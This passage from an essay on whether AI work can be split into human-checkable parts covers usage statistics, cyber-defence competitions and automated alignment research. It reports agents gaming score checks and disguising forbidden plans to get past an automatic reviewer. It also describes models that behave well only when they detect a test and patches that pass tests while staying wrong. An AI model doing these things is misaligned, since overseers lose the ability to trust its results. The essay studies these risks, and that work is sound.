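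In these experiments, comparing the result with a known final answer shows that a join has failed. The clinic's staff might not notice a failed join in the booking system until patients arrive at the wrong time.

### Shortening tasks during training

Developers can also divide a task so that a model learns it more easily. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that needed the same reasoning but different numbers of actions. More actions alone made training unstable, partly because it became harder to tell which decisions had led to success or failure.

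They tried two ways of shortening the tasks: letting the agent use larger actions that each bundle several steps, and splitting the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved performance on web navigation, Sudoku and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Agents trained this way also did better on versions of the tasks that were longer than the ones they had practised.

Of these methods, only subgoals clearly help a supervisor. A subgoal gives a person a natural place to stop the agent and inspect the result, while bundling actions removes places to stop. In *Act More, Decide Less* (2026), agents that learned to bundle their actions improved their success by 7.0% to 31.3% and made 7.4% to 78.9% fewer separate decisions. That saves time, but anyone who wants to approve each decision must then approve several actions at once. In the same experiments, standard training did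 not teach agents where to end one bundle and begin the next, so choosing where to divide a task is evidently a separate skill.

Practice on short tasks does not always carry over to long ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small model on four-step tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. On the later steps of an eight-step task, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time, even when all the earlier steps were correct. At that rate, it would get four steps in a row right about 22% of the time, so compounding errors can account for most of the failures. Training directly on the longer tasks gave better results. The longer tasks also gave the model more to keep track of, which may have mattered more than the number of steps.

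### How people divide work with Claude

None of these experiments had a person checking each part. Anthropic's records of how people use Claude come closer, because someone in a conversation can read each reply before asking for more. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared a million conversations from November 2025 with a million calls to Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to Claude. Each API record contains one request and one response.

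Claude supplied the measurements by answering questions about each record. It estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI, rated how much decision-making the user had left to it on a scale from 1 to 5, and judged whether it had completed the task. The rating measures how much autonomy the user granted, which is different from how often the user intervened. For example, a request to translate a paragraph needs no further input but scores low because it leaves Claude few decisions.

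| | Conversations | Single API calls |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours, by extrapolation | 3.5 hours |

In API calls, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of more than five hours. It fell much more slowly in conversations. Appel and colleagues suggest that this is because a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct Claude after each one. The slower decline is what we would expect from the arithmetic of checking, and the difference between 3.5 and 19 hours is large.

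Other factors could explain this result, however. Users choose which tasks to bring, and someone who expects Claude to fail at a 15-hour task may never ask, so the long tasks in the records may be unusually suitable for Claude. People also bring different work to the two services, and firms choose API tasks that they think they can automate. An API call may also come from the middle of a longer session, which would make it part of a job that has already been divided.

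Another weakness is that Claude judges its own success. Claude can see whether a user seemed satisfied, but not whether a spreadsheet gave wrong totals a week later. Appel and colleagues compared the ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and claim only that the ratings point in the right direction. If faults are harder to notice in longer work, the ratings will understate how quickly success falls as work gets longer. The same may have happened with the workers in Mertens and colleagues' study.

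The autonomy people gave Claude, meaning how many of the decisions they left to it, was only loosely related to the length or difficulty of the work. Claude estimated that requests to develop or repair software would take a person 3.3 hours on average, and requests for help with everyday life 1.8 hours, but the average autonomy score was about 3.5 for both. The success rate was 61% for software and 78% for everyday life. In conversations, users gave Claude slightly more autonomy when a request took more education to understand. Autonomy was lower in API calls than in conversations at every level of education.

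### What later editions of the index changed

Agents have since made task length harder to measure from such records. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition that Claude Code, its programming agent, splits a job into small API calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. A month of programming could therefore appear in the data as thousands of short tasks, even if the user gave only one instruction.

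The March edition also has some evidence that people get better at working in steps. Users who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through several versions with Claude. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than other users', or about 4 points more after adjusting for the task, model, country and type of use. They may have learned to divide and correct the work, but the difference may also exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

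For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Claude had few decisions to make in calculations and translations, but many in websites, games and presentations. Types of output with higher autonomy tended to use more computation (correlation 0.68). This looks like the link between length and autonomy described in the first section, but computation measures how much text the model handles, not how long a person would need to do the task.

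The same edition shows how much autonomy depends on the product. A typical conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human instruction. Across all outputs, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from users delegating more within the same kinds of task. Writing a blog post can't require that extra autonomy, since other users get one while making more of the decisions themselves. But giving one instruction is easier than giving thirteen, so people may not divide work even when they can.

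### Research judgement and reviewers' time

Open-ended research is harder to divide into checkable parts because nobody knows at the start which parts will be needed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies with unpublished research questions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

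These two cases show that an agent can finish the engineering without producing research that specialists accept, though they are too few to show how often this happens. A program can confirm that code runs and that an experiment has finished, but only someone who understands the research question can judge whether the experiment answers it. Dividing the engineering into smaller parts would not provide that judgement.

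Even when people can check every part, their time also limits how much they can review. The experts who graded office work for Patwardhan and colleagues took about 27% as long as the professionals had taken to do it. At that rate, a company whose AI systems wrote as much code as twenty programmers would need more than five full-time reviewers. If checking took a twentieth as long as writing the code, one would be enough. These figures leave out the time people spend writing instructions for each part and testing how the parts fit together, which grows as they divide the work into more parts.

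A company with too few reviewers may let some of them approve work they have not read. The project would still appear to be checked part by part, with a human signature after each one, but the AI system would be making the decisions.

### When division lowers required autonomy

Dividing long work into parts works best when checks also cover how the parts fit together. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Lean checks each step and how the steps fit together, so nobody has to approve Claude's choice of intermediate results. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so Claude did not have to discover whether it was true.

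A job can also need little autonomy if only a few of its steps have consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. A supervisor whose approval was required for those two actions could have controlled both changes without reviewing the other 96. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would still need to know who the right person was, which the message alone might not show.

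Division helps much less when the difficult decisions concern the whole. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists failures in which agents lose track of an earlier decision, call a half-finished job done, or gradually drift from their goal. A reviewer who sees one part at a time can miss all of these, because each part may follow its own instruction well. The ratings of occupational tasks have a similar limitation, since they cover work that employers have already divided.

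In the migraine programme, someone could divide the year's work into hundreds of limited jobs, such as calculating how many patients to recruit or drafting a consent form. Specialists could check most of them. But someone would still have to choose the dose, decide which jobs were worth doing, and notice when results from one hospital made the plan for another unsafe. If the company's directors keep those decisions, the AI system needs little autonomy, but the programme depends on the directors' judgement and can move only as fast as they decide. If an AI system writes the plan and combines the results, it again makes most of the consequential decisions. The directors could then check every job and find no mistakes even though the programme was testing the wrong dose.

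## Whether the tasks that matter for safety are narrow and checkable

People who want AI to help make AI safer may face the same problem as the directors of the migraine programme, because that work also consists of many limited jobs and a few judgements about the whole. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the help he would most want from very advanced AI: designing the next generation of AI systems safely, dealing with urgent dangers such as reckless developers, improving coordination between governments and companies, advising on hard decisions, and advancing science where that helps with the rest. Each of these strategic tasks is too large to classify as a whole.

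### Eight strategic tasks

The table below classifies eight smaller tasks. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and they describe the tasks, not how well AI systems do them.

| Task | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | High: an input that crashes the program proves the flaw | Low: one main skill, though programs differ | Low: the search runs on a copy of the program |
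| Patching software flaws | Middling: tests can miss a bad repair | Fairly low: the repairer must also know what the program is for | Low: the program's maintainers can approve each patch |
| Formally verifying critical code | Very high for the proof, lower for the specification | Low: logic and programming | Low: a failed proof only wastes time |
| Alignment research with a measurable score | High for the score, middling for what it stands for | Fairly low: training methods for known faults | Low: people choose the score and the rules |
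| Conceptual alignment research | Low: no experiment or proof settles the question in time | High: philosophy, computer science and forecasting | Middling: the researcher chooses the assumptions, but others decide whether to act on them |
| Designing medical countermeasures | Middling: laboratory tests are quick, but trials on people are slow | High: biology, chemistry, manufacturing and medicine | Fairly low: doctors and regulators approve each trial |
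| Monitoring compliance with an AI agreement | High for a violation that someone has found, low for a report that there are none | High: computer chips, electricity use, satellite images and law | Low for reporting, high for deciding how to respond |
| Advising on strategy | Low: the outcome comes late, only once, and depends partly on luck | Very high: technology, politics and economics | Middling: leaders decide, but the adviser chooses which options they see |

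Of the eight safety tasks, three (finding flaws, verifying code and scored alignment research) are narrow and checkable, and patching comes close. This share isn't comparable with the share among ordinary digital tasks, which is roughly a third by the loosest cut-off, because the eight were deliberately chosen as a mixture.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, which people must still get right. This is feasible for a program that controls who may copy an AI model, where the specification might require two officials' keys for every copy. It is not feasible today for the model's behaviour as a whole, because nobody knows how to write "this system will not deceive its users" as a mathematical statement. Carlsmith counts gaining the ability to formally verify that AI systems are safe as one possible milestone toward solving the larger problem.

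Medical countermeasures include vaccines and drugs against a pathogen that someone might design using AI. A laboratory can quickly test whether an antibody sticks to a virus, so an AI system could propose thousands of candidates and learn from the results. Finding out whether the antibody protects people without harming them requires a trial, which has all the difficulties of the migraine programme.

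Monitoring is easy to check only when it finds a possible violation. Suppose governments agree to ban training models above a certain size without permission. If an AI system flags a warehouse that uses as much electricity as a large data centre, inspectors can visit it. If the system reports no violations, there may be none, or it may have missed them all. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help make a global pause in AI development possible through monitoring, enforcement and negotiation, but that it may not help much if the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

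### Finding and repairing software flaws

Cyber defence has the clearest evidence, largely because of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including the download tool curl, for the systems to find and patch. A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch, because a working patch saves developers more effort.

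Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That is 86% and 68% of the total, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later put the number of unplanted flaws found at 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

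DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. This understates the cost per flaw, because one flaw could involve several tasks and different teams often found the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total spent on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams patched. A single team would have spent less because it would not have duplicated its rivals' work.

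Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using only an older technique, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until it crashes. Newer results come from real software. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their own teams because they depended on a cloud set-up that no longer existed. After the researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects. DARPA also paid the finalists to search important software after the competition, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by the time the payments ended in March 2026. These discoveries are useful, but nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed.

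A flaw is easier to confirm than a patch because one example proves that a flaw exists. A developer can run the program on the suspicious input and see whether it crashes. A patch has to block every input that could trigger the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, but a tester can try only some of the possible inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving two AI agents an input that triggered each planted flaw and asking for patches. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. Automatic checks tested whether the patched program could still be built, no longer failed on the input and passed its other tests. Experts then read the patches that passed and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 were wrong.

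Some of these patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of iterations, without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but gave images the wrong colours at the edges. The top two teams' systems did better in the competition, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Both systems tested their patches against several inputs that triggered the bug before submitting them.

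Claude Code's patches cost about $120 to produce, but reviewing them took a week of expert work. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 45 minutes for each patch that passed the automatic checks. At this price, a company could generate patches for thousands of flaws and still not have enough experts to approve them.

Confirming that a flaw does not exist is harder still. The organisers sent the teams 13 warnings like those that code-scanning programs produce, five of them false. Three teams accepted a warning mainly when they had an input that triggered the flaw. They could not identify any of the five as false, because failing to find such an input proves very little. Teams that asked a language model to judge could reject warnings, but they made more mistakes.

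### Alignment research with a score

Researchers can also provoke some faults in AI models on demand, using benchmarks on which the models visibly misbehave. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could use such benchmarks to reduce ten faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's false belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

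For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results but couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

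The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closes. A model that improves from 0.2 to 0.6 on a benchmark has closed half of its gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% on the problem of agreeing with false beliefs to 96% on exploiting loopholes in a goal, and the score for deception was 82%.

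For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, but the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. Picking the highest score from so many attempts also rewards luck. If chance moved scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was. The study shows that repeated trial and error can beat an expert's single attempt, but not that the agents have better ideas.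 Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their scores, which suggests that expert guidance adds little when agents can test so many methods.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced faults such as political bias with very little human help.

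A high score matters only if the improvement extends beyond the scored benchmarks. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the top method improved the model's result on all ten. The gains also held when they used selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also had an AI auditor try to provoke the fault in each model in conversations of up to five turns, and the trained models behaved better for almost every fault and conversation length. Improvements from training against only one benchmark did not carry over, so the variety of scores seems to have been important.

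These tests are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about the faults that worry safety researchers most, because someone already knew how to provoke and measure each of the ten faults tested. An AI system could pass every test by behaving well whenever it detected signs of one. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

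They also tried the method on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for it. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise a score based on the conversations with the AI auditor, so the result doesn't show that the improvement extends beyond those conversations.

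A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automatic reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a winning method, though the monitor may have missed some cheating.

### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, as in Chen and colleagues' study. In "normal science", they also ask whether an experiment was sound, how to interpret it and what it predicts. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because mathematicians have strong methods for judging proofs. In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue, as in philosophy or forecasts of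 the distant future.

These categories depend on the evidence available when someone judges the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers have trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Others can repeat such an experiment, vary it and test rival explanations. He considers this work easier than biology in some respects, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He is more worried about work such as identifying new threats, clarifying what an agent is, or planning an overall strategy. Experts have long disagreed about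 such questions, which suggests that people are poor at judging the answers.

When people can't judge a piece of research directly, they can consider how its author usually works. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of the professors who wrote it. Researchers could build similar trust in an AI system by training it on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that they can still check. Good results would be evidence that the system also does well on problems that are too hard to check. This fails if the system deliberately does good work only where it expects someone to check.

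Carlsmith is hopeful mainly because automated experiments could help people evaluate conceptual work. Researchers might ask physicists who don't know string theory to judge new results in that field with help from AI, then compare their verdicts with specialists' verdicts. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. AI agents could run and improve many such experiments. But researchers need to know the right answer to score a method, and a method that works for string theory may not work for AI strategy, where specialists don't agree. Carlsmith recognises this problem, but points out that philosophers often agree about whether a particular objection is strong even when they disagree about the larger question.

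Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) focuses on the last step, in which a developer combines all the research to estimate how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI researchers are honest and every individual result is correct.

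Suppose a developer has five safety tests, each of which misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, a dangerous system passes all five tests only once in 100,000 times. Now suppose that half of each test's misses happen because the system recognises that it is being tested, in which case it passes all five. A dangerous system then passes every test about once in 20 times, yet a reviewer who checked the tests one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. If the developer initially thought there was a 20% chance that the system was dangerous, passing all five tests should reduce that to about 1 in 400,000 if the misses are independent, but only to about 1 in 80 if they share this cause.

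Human researchers can make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be harder to notice when AI researchers make it. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming\_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a developer might discover this one only after releasing a dangerous system.

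Bowkis and colleagues identify a real weakness in plans for automated research, but they don't measure how often combined assessments go wrong. Chen and colleagues' results can't settle the matter, because their benchmarks already supplied the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard. Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do it well enough to build an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers, which could then help with what remains. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can reliably combine the evidence before they have that help, not about whether AI systems can run experiments.

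### Share of the work and bottlenecks

The value of the checkable tasks depends on how it is measured. One measure is their share of the work. If AI systems can do the work that takes up 70% of the hours in a safety project, and people can check the results, the researchers have much more time for everything else. The other measure is how much the remaining work limits the whole project. If that 70% became instant and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. This is the same limit that Gwern applied to trading.

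Checking reduces the gain further. The right-hand column assumes that checking the automated work takes people a tenth as long as doing it used to.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

A 3.3-fold speed-up would shorten a ten-year research programme to about three years, which could make a great difference. But safety research also has to keep up with research that makes AI systems more capable, and Carlsmith notes that this capabilities research has many more clear metrics to improve on. If 90% of capabilities research became instant but only 70% of alignment research did, capabilities research would go 10 times as fast and alignment research only 3.3 times as fast, so alignment could fall behind.

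The uncheckable part can also limit how reliable the result is. Suppose a safety decision turns out well only if the experiments are sound, which has a 95% chance, and someone draws the right conclusion from them, which has a 70% chance. The decision then has about a 67% chance of turning out well. Perfect experiments would raise that only to 70%, while a 90% chance of drawing the right conclusion would raise it to about 86%.

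The uncheckable part is fixed in these calculations, but experiments can shrink it. For example, people could once only argue about whether an AI system might deceive its developers during training. Now that models are more capable, researchers can test some of those arguments. If automated experiments keep turning conceptual questions into ones that can be tested, the uncheckable part may fall from 30% to 20% or 10%. Carlsmith's plan depends partly on this, and nobody yet knows how many of the questions can be made testable.

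The share standard suits cyber defence fairly well, because each correct patch is useful even if nobody repairs the next flaw, but an attacker may need only one missed flaw. The bottleneck standard suits the decision to release a powerful AI system, where many good experiments can't make up for a wrong conclusion. Yudkowsky's claim that no output people can check would be enough to save the world also relies on the bottleneck standard.

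People could make the uncheckable decisions themselves at first. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that people might make the strategic choices until later AI systems are good enough to trust with them. However, Redwood Research expects that human labour could quickly become uncompetitive. This plan would therefore require either a way to slow down competitors or a safe way to hand over the decisions later.

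### Attackers and general-purpose agents

Work that is easy to check can help attackers as well as defenders. An input that proves a program has a flaw can also be the start of an attack. Finding flaws is the easier half of the defenders' work and the half attackers need most, since attackers don't have to write a correct patch or persuade users to install it. Attackers and defenders can also both use an automatic check for crashes to train a system to find flaws. DARPA says that adversaries already use AI to make their attacks more effective.

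The same is true of some other tasks in the table. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps a chemist avoid them, but it could also help someone find one to use. Developers can use a benchmark for deception to train a model to deceive less or, by reversing the score, to deceive more. Whether a checkable task improves safety therefore also depends on who can do it first and how quickly others can use the results.

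A general system may also do a narrow task. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws, two more than the specialised MultiRetrieval. Chen and colleagues' agents were also built on a general model, and they searched the literature, wrote programs and planned experiments to raise a few scores.

Systems with tightly limited steps can still do valuable security work and compete with freer designs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the company Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Another company, Theori, gave its agents as much freedom as it could. Trail of Bits came second with 219 points and Theori third with 211. The scores don't show which design is better, because Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong submissions, and both systems seem to have broken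 down partway through.

Someone who uses a general agent for a narrow task has to limit the agent as well as the task. They can withhold internet access, give the agent only a copy of the program, and require a person's approval before any patch leaves the test machine. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their secret benchmarks, using the operating system to block access to the questions rather than trusting the agents not to look at them.
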